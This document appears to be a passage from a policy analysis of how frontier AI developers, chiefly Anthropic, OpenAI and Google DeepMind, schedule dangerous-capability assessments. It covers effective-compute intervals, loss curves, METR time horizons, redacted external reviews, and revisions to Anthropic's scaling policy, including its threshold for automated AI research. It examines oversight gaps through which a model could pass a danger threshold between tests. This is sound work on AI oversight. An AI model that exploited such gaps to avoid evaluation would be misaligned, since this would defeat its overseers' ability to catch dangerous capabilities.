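The public received much less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) published its main conclusions, including that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this was to protect confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even this was difficult, because describing some of the redactions clearly would have revealed what they covered.

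METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were both very uncertain about it. Publishing it would not have settled every question, but the ambiguity makes the redactions a bigger problem, because other experts might have interpreted the evidence differently and could not see it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and other internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but its access led it to object that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who had read only the public report would have had much less basis for that objection.

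The review came out on November 5, almost four months after the date of those models. Effective compute doubles in that time if it grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's illustration. At 81-fold a year, it grows 3.9-fold, nearly a whole assessment interval. A review that late can correct the record and improve the next report, but it can't stop a model from overshooting.

Even a report with no redactions can be hard to check. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. But the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability and a staff survey, and gave readers only summaries of it.

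### Ways to make the figures checkable

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to go beyond occasional reviews by embedding evaluators from several independent organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key measurements. The three measurements it proposes are the share of AI research done by AI, the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of compute. An effective-compute multiple is not among them, but evaluators with that access could check one.

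An outside evaluator could check whether the company followed the rule without publishing anything sensitive. The evaluator would choose fresh text, run the company's saved baseline models and the new model on it, and refit the scaling curve. They would then use the training logs to find when the run passed the fourfold threshold in effective compute. They could publish a single sentence stating whether an assessment had been due and whether it had started on time. The main obstacles would be staff time and the company's willingness to grant access. The company would also have to keep its baseline models, and the evaluator would have to confirm that they were the right ones.

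The confidentiality rules would allow such a sentence. Under Anthropic's policy of July 2026, external reviewers cannot disclose proprietary details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but they can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of the company. Reviewing organisations cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewer. These are good conditions, but Anthropic requires a full external review in only two cases. The first is when a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the redactions prevent readers from judging the report's conclusions. The second is when the trust asks for a review, which may then be private.

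The same policy provides for a third-party compliance review about once a year, but this is a much weaker check on a number because it covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". If the fourfold interval were still in force, a reviewer could confirm that staff had calculated a multiple, recorded it and had the right person sign it off. The company would pass even if staff had recorded 3.6 when the true figure was 4.1. Such a review would still have caught the assessment that finished three days late, and it could catch a company that had stopped calculating multiples. But the reviews are about a year apart, and even at ninefold yearly growth, effective compute would quadruple in less time than that.

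Outsiders could check how the rule was applied if companies published their models' losses on a shared test set. OpenAI and Anthropic have each released a loss curve, and Kaplan says he is eager to collaborate on shared measures. The companies would have to report loss per character. An independent body would have to supply the text, keep it out of training data and have older models retested whenever the text changed.

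If companies shared their losses, outsiders could detect a large advance that a company had failed to mention. They could not determine its effective-compute multiple from the losses, and they would miss gains from reinforcement learning unless the companies also shared scores on a common set of private tasks.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and that an independent auditor verify the figures. In its example, a company spends 64% of its compute on research into stronger capabilities and 19% on serving customers. Larsen and Dean designed the scheme to slow AI development, not to schedule tests, and outsiders can't work out from a company-wide percentage how much compute went into one model. An auditor with access to the records probably could. The auditor's figure would replace the outside estimates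 Kaplan complained about, but the gain from better methods would remain unverified. backslashN saw a related problem in Anthropic's low compute figures, which seemed bad for international agreements that depend on verifying compute.

These remedies depend on the company's cooperation unless a government compels disclosure. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions in METR's assessment as a condition of having it at all, but urged Congress to subpoena the full version. If legislators kept it confidential, they could see the evidence without exposing it to competitors, though they would still need people with the skill to check it.

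## Whether fourfold to sixfold steps match observed capability growth

An assessment interval is short enough if dangerous ability grows by less than the distance from the alarm to the threshold between two assessments. To check this, an outsider needs to know how fast effective compute grows and how much ability increases with it. The leading developers have not published the growth rate of effective compute. Public data on ability are good for programming but poor for biological weapons.

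### The loss curves

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 for 13 of its models. From 2022 until February 2026, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out OpenAI's newest internal model. The ratio depends on the choice of fit, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times.

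Loss is a poor guide for spacing assessments on the flat part of the curve. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same loss, although they came out nearly three years apart. The post concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training, except for the larger GPT-4.5.

Converting these losses into effective compute requires an exponent, which OpenAI has not published. Suppose the loss starts at 0.90, roughly GPT-4o's level, and follows a plain power law. With an exponent of 0.05, a fourfold increase in effective compute lowers the loss to 0.84, which takes 33 months at the old rate and 4.6 months at the new one. With an exponent of 0.02, a fourfold increase takes 13 months at the old rate and 1.9 at the new one. These results depend too much on the exponent to give a useful estimate of the growth rate, but with either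 exponent, a company that used loss to schedule its tests would have to test about seven times as often once the rate changed.

It is unclear whether the new rate will last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw objects that METR left out the most obvious explanation. According to gw, it was common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied the methods it had accumulated and then scaled up quickly on chips it already had. gw does not insist that this is what happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat.

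If gw is right, the steep slope is a burst of catching up and will flatten. The burst could still be dangerous, because capabilities can grow by several intervals' worth within one or two models.

Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on December 4, gives gw some support. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had never stopped falling. One would expect a smaller bend from a company with less catching up to do. But Anthropic's curve does seem to bend, which suggests that catching up may not be the only cause.

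More strangely, METR saw no change of trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index or its own METR Capability Index at the time of the break in OpenAI's loss, although it thinks loss probably reflects some aspects of intelligence. In a December 5 note, of a type that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports, three METR researchers suggested a possible explanation. Models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for example in a long chain of reasoning, and a model can improve at this while its loss hardly changes. OpenAI's models have differed over time in the balance between this ability and the one reflected in loss, and both indices let models write as much as they need.

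If the indices are accurate, loss failed to reflect most of OpenAI's progress before 2026 and has overstated progress since. A schedule based on loss would have included too few assessments in the first period and would include more than necessary now. Extra assessments take up staff time, but too few could let a model pass a threshold unnoticed.

### How fast measured ability has grown

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. It also fitted several curves to past data on four measures, including the index, and checked how well each curve predicted data it had held back. Epoch AI reports strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four (its index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks), apparently because of reasoning models. Ivanov gives Epoch's figure for the leading models as 16.6 points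 a year.

In its assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, doubts this attribution. The 2024 acceleration in Epoch's index was really an acceleration at OpenAI, and Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025. Each company's slope then roughly doubled, once. nostalgebraist asks why the change at Anthropic should not simply be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI.

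Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI labour has roughly doubled the speed of progress, but thinks some of the recent gain came from progress getting easier, as it did with reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning gave a one-off gain, progress would remain fast but steady, and a company could shorten its assessment interval once. If AI labour is responsible, progress may keep accelerating, in which case any interval fixed in months would allow more and more progress between assessments.

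The shape of the growth is also uncertain. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph of Anthropic's models, which uses the company's own version of Epoch's index and has a trend of 29 points a year. The data also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. A jump is harder to catch than a steeper slope because the whole increase falls between two models, so a developer that tested only finished models could not stop partway.

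If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a fourfold increase takes 7.6 months. Anthropic's models, which improve by 29 points a year, gain about 18 points in that time. OpenAI's o1 was 15.5 points above GPT-4o on the same scale, so a fourfold interval could contain a larger advance than the arrival of reasoning models. If effective compute grew 81-fold a year, the interval would be half as long and the gain about 9 points.

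However, index points are hard to relate to danger because their spacing comes from a statistical model. Epoch AI changed that model in November 2026, according to the publication list in its *Our latest work*. Time horizons are easier to interpret. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which it succeeds half the time. METR originally found that time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and found that public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours.

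By these figures, loss was a poor yardstick before 2026. With an exponent of 0.05, OpenAI's loss implied one fourfold step in 33 months, but time horizons grow about 26-fold over that period at the old doubling time of seven months. With the flatter exponent of 0.02, one step takes 13 months, and time horizons still grow almost fourfold.

### What each interval allows

The table shows how much time horizons would grow between assessments if they double every 3.6 months. The columns use the two illustrative growth rates for effective compute from Anthropic's 2026 policy.

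| Interval | Growth in time horizon at 9x a year | Growth in time horizon at 81x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2.1x | 1.4x |
| Fourfold | 4.3x | 2.1x |
| Sixfold | 6.6x | 2.6x |
| Three months | 1.8x | 1.8x |
| Six months | 3.2x | 3.2x |

Faster growth in effective compute makes the compute intervals look safer because the table holds the growth of ability fixed. Each fourfold step then comes sooner and contains less new ability, but the testers have to run assessments more often.

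Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it can handle tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours, about a month of work, and sets its alarm at 40 hours. The last model assessed was just below the alarm. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, the next assessment under a fourfold interval begins when the model's time horizon is about 172 hours, already past the danger threshold. If effective compute grows 81-fold a year, the assessment begins at 83 hours, well below the threshold. A six-month clause would start it at 127 hours, and the horizon would reach 154 hours after a month of testing. At ninefold growth, the calendar clause would therefore prevent an overshoot that the compute clause allowed, but only narrowly, and only if the testers brought out everything the model could do.

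The calendar clause has become weaker, though, because six months of progress now multiplies time horizons by 3.2, up from 1.8 when they doubled every seven months. To keep growth between tests to a factor of 1.8, a company would have to test about every three months, the interval that Anthropic abandoned in 2024.

The best argument for spacing assessments by effective compute is that the schedule should adjust automatically to the pace of progress. If better methods make both effective compute and capability grow twice as fast, assessments come twice as often, and each step contains about as much new capability as before. This works only if the unit captures whatever caused the acceleration, and a unit based on pretraining misses the part that came from reinforcement learning.

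Redwood Research roughly estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute corresponds to one human standard deviation of improvement, which makes a fourfold step 0.6 standard deviations and a sixfold step 0.8. A model that had matched the median person in some group would, after a fourfold step, match someone at about the 73rd percentile. That seems a reasonable distance between assessments, though single releases have exceeded it on some tasks. Redwood found that o1-preview, o1 and o3 were each about one standard deviation better than the last at competitive programming and at a mathematics exam. On those tasks, each release was therefore equivalent to about a tenfold increase in effective compute, more than any of the three companies' intervals and more than Anthropic's sixfold buffer. The figure is probably near the top of the range, because reinforcement learning works best on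 these kinds of task.

### How far to trust the time horizons

The doubling time seems fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. METR had treated the average time of successful attempts as exact, which ignores people who failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If the same margin applies to the 3.6-month figure, a fourfold step at ninefold yearly growth multiplies time horizons by between 3.8 and 5.1. METR may also have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, an untested bias that could change the doubling time.

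The horizons are much less certain. A systematic error the size of the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects all models equally cancels out in comparisons between models, but not when a developer compares a model with a danger in the outside world. At ninefold yearly growth, a sixfold buffer corresponds to a 6.6-fold increase in time horizon. If the true threshold is 2.3 times lower than the developer thinks, the buffer shrinks to a 2.9-fold increase, which is less than the increase from a single fourfold step.

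Long tasks cause most of the difficulty. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. It also found the trend somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. From May, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its existing tasks could not give reliable figures above 16 hours. The November results use newer, harder tasks, so a model's growth from 10 hours to 27 is partly a comparison between two sets of tasks.

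Equal multiples of time horizon aren't equal steps in ability either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and outside that range it rises roughly with the logarithm of the time. A model therefore gets from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models had passed that range by early 2025, when their time horizons reached about an hour. Some of their earlier growth therefore required little new ability, and a fourfold increase today probably represents more new ability than one did in 2023. This makes the case for the original intervals somewhat weaker than the table suggests.

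### The growth rate nobody has published

Whether the developer in the example above tests its model in time depends on whether the 9-fold or the 81-fold figure applies, and neither is a measurement. Outsiders can only infer a rate from estimates of compute and efficiency.

Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic's quarterly compute bill reached almost $10 billion by the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. But that money also pays for serving customers, and Kaplan's ceiling of 10<sup>26</sup> operations for most of the 2026 models suggests that individual training runs have grown much more slowly.

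Estimates of efficiency are even further apart. The small-scale experiment by Patel and Han implied a gain of 1.57-fold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at successive models that reached a given level of ability with less training compute than any before them. Using a subjectively weighted average of the trends at different levels, it finds that the compute required halves about every two months. This estimate is for matching an existing level of ability, and it need not apply to a company trying to surpass its own best model.

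Davidson has heard rumours of tenfold efficiency gains a year inside AI companies. At that rate, with constant training compute, a fourfold step would take 7.2 months, and time horizons would grow fourfold in that time. If compute per run also tripled each year, the step would take 4.9 months and time horizons would grow 2.6-fold. At Patel and Han's rate, with constant compute, the step would take just over three years and time horizons would grow about 1,200-fold. An interval that long would be indefensible, but a company would be using one if it tracked only the kind of pretraining gains in their experiment and did not enlarge its runs.

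Davidson asks companies to publish the figures that would narrow this range, including how well their new methods perform at the previous year's scale.

### Biology and cyberattacks

Developers designed the intervals for dangerous abilities, and a general index can rise at a different rate from any one of them. Time horizons are most directly relevant to automated AI research, one of the three dangers in most safety policies, because METR draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though from very different starting levels. The growth factors in the table would roughly apply to skills relevant to biological weapons if those skills had a similar doubling time, but that is a large assumption. Unlike much laboratory work, METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a computer, and AI agents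 did worse on messier tasks.

Cyberattack skills are easier to score, but models can reach the maximum score on the tests. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, could at best tie that score. The size of the interval between assessments might matter most at this stage, but the benchmark can't show whether ability grew by a tenth or tenfold between the two models.

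Biology scores can be too erratic to reveal a trend. Taken at face value, Claude 3 Opus's weak results on Anthropic's biological design tests would mean it was less dangerous than the older Claude 2.1.

A useful series would need several successive models, equally good elicitation each time, and the same test, hard enough that scores can keep rising. Developers have reasons to break all three conditions. They replace tests that have become too easy and improve their elicitation as they learn, which improves each assessment but makes it harder to compare with the last. They could still rerun a few old models with the new tests and methods. Without such comparisons, a general index is only a proxy. Gains from reasoning models have been uneven, which suggests that the index could be wrong by a factor of several for a particular skill.

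### Whether the numbers were ever justified

Critics object that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each built a safety commitment around a numerical interval without showing that dangerous capabilities grow slowly enough for that interval to be safe. Later data strengthen this objection. At plausible growth rates, a fourfold step might double a model's time horizon or more than quadruple it, and OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved for nearly three years while its models became far more capable. The seemingly precise intervals were therefore compatible with almost any amount of progress between assessments.

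The fourfold step can be defended on the grounds that in 2023 there was no good data series from which to derive a number, and a developer that waited for one would have had no schedule. Regular spacing is much better than none. If a company assessed its models only once a year, their time horizons would grow about tenfold between assessments at the current rate. If it assessed them at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and effective compute grew ninefold a year, their time horizons would grow 4.3-fold between assessments. Anthropic had also left itself room to shorten the interval as the danger grew.

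Effective compute was also a better choice than raw compute. Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking personally, similarly argues in a comment quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase that perplexity is a better guide than compute alone, even if it isn't exactly the right measure. Tenobrus's reason is that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research appears to come from using compute more efficiently.

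This is a convincing defence of the first choice in 2023, but it became less convincing with each year that passed without evidence for the number, because following the rule should have produced that evidence. Every assessment gave the company new scores and should have given it a new effective-compute multiple. After four or five rounds, staff could have plotted the scores against the multiples and seen roughly how much capability a fourfold step added, at least on tests they had kept the same. They may have done so privately, but Anthropic's public accounts of its assessments gave no multiples, so readers could not tell whether the company still used fourfold because the evidence supported it or because nobody had checked.

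## How companies revised or dropped compute intervals

Google DeepMind dropped its sixfold interval in February 2025, OpenAI dropped its twofold interval that April, and Anthropic dropped its fourfold interval in February 2026. Each company described in words how far a model must have advanced before it needs a new assessment, rather than setting a better-supported multiple.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

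OpenAI's second *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless OpenAI's existing safeguards already address the risk. Examples include every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, agents that substantially advance the frontier even if only its own staff use them, and minor updates that prove unexpectedly capable. OpenAI also built up a set of automated tests it could run often enough to keep pace with frequent releases.

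This closed a serious gap, because a model like o3, whose pretraining loss was almost the same as GPT-4o's, might never have triggered the twofold clause. Under the new rule, OpenAI has to assess any such model it plans to release. For models OpenAI doesn't plan to release, the new rule is looser than the twofold clause. That clause applied to any model whose effective compute had more than doubled, while the new examples include an internal system only if it is an agent and OpenAI considers the advance substantial.

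In the second version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind said it intended to evaluate its most powerful models regularly, along with any model that might show an exceptional increase in capability, but it didn't define "regularly". It still planned to set alarms that would go off before a model could reach a dangerous level between evaluations. To set them, testers need to know how much a model might advance before the next evaluation, and Google had just removed its only figures for that. Version 3.0 (September 2025) was more definite. Google would assess each new frontier model at its first external release, and later versions if they had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better, though it gave no number for "materially".

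### Anthropic's preliminary assessment

Anthropic kept its multiple for longer but changed what it was for. In October 2024 it introduced a preliminary assessment, in which staff checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last fully assessed model. A model met this standard if it had at least four times the effective compute of that earlier model, or if six months' worth of post-training methods had accumulated. If neither was true, "no further testing" was necessary, although the Responsible Scaling Officer could still order a full assessment.

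Staff could now point to the written fourfold figure to justify skipping a test, as well as to decide when one was due. A model with an estimated multiple of 3.6 could go on sale without a full assessment if the last assessment was less than six months old.

Anthropic left this trigger unchanged in version 2.2 of May 2025, the last version before the rewrite. Before the rewrite, it had also started to use triggers with no number. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on sabotage risk for every later frontier model "clearly exceeding" that model's capabilities. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, one of its capability thresholds. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic was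 therefore still using a precise rule to schedule assessments, although their results now depended on judgement.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Two weeks later, in version 3.0, Anthropic removed the preliminary assessment, the fourfold trigger and the six-month clause. It promised instead to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models' capabilities, the ways they might cause catastrophe, the safeguards in place and the overall level of risk. If, between reports, it released a model it judged "significantly more capable than any of the models covered" in the latest report, it would publish a discussion of what had changed. It would do the same within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models.

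Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. Under its earlier policies, it had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever other developers did. It now argued that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It therefore separated the measures it would take regardless of its competitors from more ambitious ones that it recommended for the whole industry but would not promise to follow alone. It still promised to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it had a clear lead with a highly capable model and could not yet argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained.

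This explains why Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause, but only indirectly why it dropped the interval. Testing a model at every fourfold increase in effective compute takes staff time, but it is useful whether or not competitors do the same. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next safety level. To keep that promise, the company had to know in advance that a threshold was near. The interval and the buffer were meant to give that warning. Without the promise, a model could pass a threshold between two reports without putting Anthropic in breach of its policy.

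Another of Anthropic's reasons was that it could not yet specify in detail which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold. This applies more directly to the interval, because an exact schedule for running evaluations is less useful if the company cannot specify them in detail. Anthropic also acknowledged that its more flexible approach had a drawback, because developers may disagree about what counts as a good risk assessment.

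*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post written in a personal capacity by someone involved in the policy, anticipated the main criticism by saying that some people would be upset about the move away from "hard commitments". It responded that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

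The 2024 policy partly supports this defence. In a footnote, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. But the footnote did not mention the timing of tests. Anthropic also wrote in February 2026 that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others continued, had "not yet arisen". Preparing for a problem it thought likely may have been prudent, but critics can fairly say that the company loosened its commitments before the condition it had named was met.

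The change could also matter outside Anthropic because, according to GovAI, company frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Lawmakers who look to company practice for a testing schedule will no longer find a compute multiple in Anthropic's policy.

### What "significantly more capable" requires

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, was still the newest version listed on Anthropic's policy page on December 2.

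| Version | Trigger between regular rounds | Compared with | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 to 2.2 | "Notably more capable": fourfold effective compute, or six months of post-training methods | The last model fully assessed | Run a full assessment, ideally within about a month |
| 3.0 | "Significantly more capable", for a public release | The models in the latest Risk Report | Publish a discussion of what has changed |
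| 3.4 | "Significantly more capable", for a public release | All models whose relevant risks Anthropic has publicly analysed | Publish an analysis of the model's risks |

"Notably" and "significantly" mean much the same in ordinary English, but Anthropic attached a number only to "notably". Its August 2026 Risk Report included an unreleased successor to Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as a "noticeable improvement" but a smaller leap than the earlier Mythos Preview, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Because the model was in the report, nobody had to decide whether it needed a separate analysis. If Anthropic had released a similarly improved model a month later, readers could not have told from the word "noticeable" whether it was "significantly more capable".

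The new trigger also requires Anthropic to publish an analysis, whereas until 2026 a model that met the standard had to go through a full round of tests. Anthropic must still report evaluations of each model that a Risk Report covers, so testing continues, but the policy does not set when the tests take place.

The schedule in version 3.4 covers only models that Anthropic has released or is using internally. The first policy required staff to test a model that passed the fourfold mark even in the middle of training, but an unused model in training can now pass any multiple without triggering a report. Anthropic may well test such models anyway, though it is no longer committed to doing so.

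For models used internally, the trigger is risk rather than capability. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed" those of all the models it has already analysed publicly. A trigger based on risk makes sense because a model's danger depends partly on what the company lets it do. But the 30 days start when the company makes that determination, not when staff start using the model, so it could take a long time to decide without missing the deadline.

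Between versions 3.0 and 3.4, Anthropic changed which earlier model it compares a new model with. Suppose it releases three models after a Risk Report, each with 1.6 times the effective compute of the one before. The third has about four times the effective compute of the last model in the report, and under version 3.0 staff would have had to judge that whole difference. Under version 3.4, if Anthropic had analysed the second model's risks when it released it, staff would compare the third only with the second and might reasonably see no significant difference. This does little harm if the earlier analysis was thorough, because the public would have an up-to-date account of a very similar model, but it does more if the analysis was thin. The wording is also ambiguous. It lists biological and chemical weapons, misalignment "or" automated research, so a model whose risks Anthropic had analysed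 in only one of these areas could arguably become the comparison model for all three.

The only fixed part of the schedule is now the six-month maximum between reports. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it triples in six months, so this limit is stricter than the old fourfold interval. The two match when growth is 16-fold a year, and above that rate the six-month limit is looser. At 81-fold a year, for example, effective compute can grow ninefold between reports. Anthropic could publish every three months, which would limit growth between reports to threefold even at that rate, but the policy doesn't require it.

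Since July 2026 a Risk Report has only had to cover models up to a date 30 days before publication. A model that staff begin to use the day after that date could therefore go without a report for about seven months instead of six. In seven months, effective compute would grow 3.6-fold at the slower rate and 13-fold at the faster one. Anthropic wanted the earlier cut-off so that staff could write thorough reports without adding last-minute developments. The judgement-based triggers are supposed to catch any large advance in the meantime, and at the faster rate Anthropic would rely on them almost entirely.

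### The 9x and 81x example

Effective compute remains in one part of Anthropic's policy, the capability threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic uses it there to illustrate how fast progress would have to become to meet the threshold, rather than to decide when to test.

Anthropic's 2024 version of this threshold would be crossed if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew, or was projected to grow, as much in one year as it had in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic put the average growth at 35-fold a year. Two years at that rate gives 35 × 35, or 1,225-fold growth, which the company rounded to about 1,000. Version 3.0 kept the idea of two years of progress in one year but left out the figures.

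Readers then pointed out that the new wording could mean doubling either the pace at which AI improves or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified in Version 3.1, in April 2026, that it meant the pace of improvement. In a footnote, it took the normal rate to be ninefold growth in effective compute per year, from threefold growth in both compute and efficiency. Doubling that rate means making two years' progress in one, which is 81-fold growth (9 × 9).

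Doubling researchers' productivity might achieve much less, because, as Anthropic noted, doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

The 2024 and 2026 figures look inconsistent. The 2026 example treats 81-fold growth in a year as double the normal rate, but by the 2024 estimate it would be only about 1.24 times the normal rate, since 35<sup>1.24</sup> is about 81. Most of the difference comes from post-training, which Anthropic included in 2024 but left out of the 2026 example. If post-training adds another factor of three, growth rises from 9-fold to 27-fold in a normal year and from 81-fold to 729-fold in a year at double the rate, much closer to the 2024 figures. An effective-compute figure is therefore hard to interpret unless its author states which improvements it includes.

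In July 2026 Anthropic made the threshold harder to cross. Under version 3.1, staff compared the actual rate of progress with the rate they would expect if AI had made no significant contribution to research. Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI's help, but stays at the usual ninefold with it. Ninefold is two successive threefold increases, so AI has doubled the rate and the threshold is arguably crossed, even though progress is no faster than before. Under version 3.4, the rate must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. If that was ninefold a year, the threshold rises to 81-fold a year.

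Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which faster progress leads to even faster progress. If AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, the existing trend may continue. The distinction is reasonable, and Anthropic admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". But a company that keeps redefining a threshold as it gets closer invites suspicion, and Anthropic made this revision only a few months before it decided that it had crossed the threshold.

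Anthropic announced that decision on November 10, in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. On November 9, it had published a document on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it said that the model did not meet the threshold, though this was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

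Zinner defends the use of expectations by arguing that benchmark trends lag behind the research that produces them. By the time the trends show that progress has doubled, the research is already done. In an earlier amendment, on November 2, Anthropic acknowledged that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. Any assessment schedule based on the scores of finished models has the same problem, whether it uses a multiple or a judgement.

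Because the threshold is numerical, outsiders could also calculate how close Anthropic was to it, which they could not do for whether a model was "significantly more capable". In its August report, Anthropic said that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR calculated from the figures in the unredacted version that the factor was 1.97. In the policy's example, that corresponds to growth of about 76-fold a year, against a threshold of 81-fold. METR could therefore argue that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

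However, the dispute also shows that a difference too small to measure reliably could decide whether a company has crossed such a threshold. When Anthropic rounded 1,225 down to 1,000 in 2024, it lowered the threshold from 2 to about 1.94 times the normal rate. A factor of 1.97 would have been over the rounded threshold, although the measures behind the two figures differ, so this does not show that Anthropic crossed its old threshold. In November the number was even less informative to outsiders, because Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them, and its redactions prevented METR from discussing the forecasts.

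### A judgement in place of a number

The best argument for the change is that a judgement can take all the evidence into account. Under the old policy, a reasoning model whose gains barely showed up in effective compute might have waited up to six months for a full assessment. Under the new policy, staff who see such a gain can call the model "significantly more capable" straight away, without a baseline curve or an agreed exponent, and publish an analysis when they release the model.

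The new schedule is in one respect easier to enforce than the old one, because outsiders can check whether a Risk Report has appeared in the last six months. They can also read the report's reasoning, except where it is redacted, and in some cases an external review. Anthropic never published its effective compute multiples, so nobody outside the company could have known if it had skipped a test at a multiple of 4.1.

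Insiders may have lost more than outsiders. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and it expanded the channels for doing so in February 2026. An employee who calculated a multiple of 4.3 for a model that had skipped its full assessment could have reported a breach under version 2.2 and shown the calculation. Under version 3.4, the same employee would have to persuade colleagues that the model is "significantly" more capable, which the policy leaves Anthropic to determine. The people who make that judgement may be under pressure to release the model, and they could stretch the meaning of "significantly" more easily than they could a number, even a badly measured one.

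Anthropic could have kept both triggers, requiring an analysis whenever effective compute had grown fourfold or staff judged a model significantly more capable for any other reason. This rule would have covered post-training gains and still given employees a clear threshold to cite. Staff would have had to calculate the multiple and occasionally run an unnecessary analysis. The collective action argument is compatible with such a rule.

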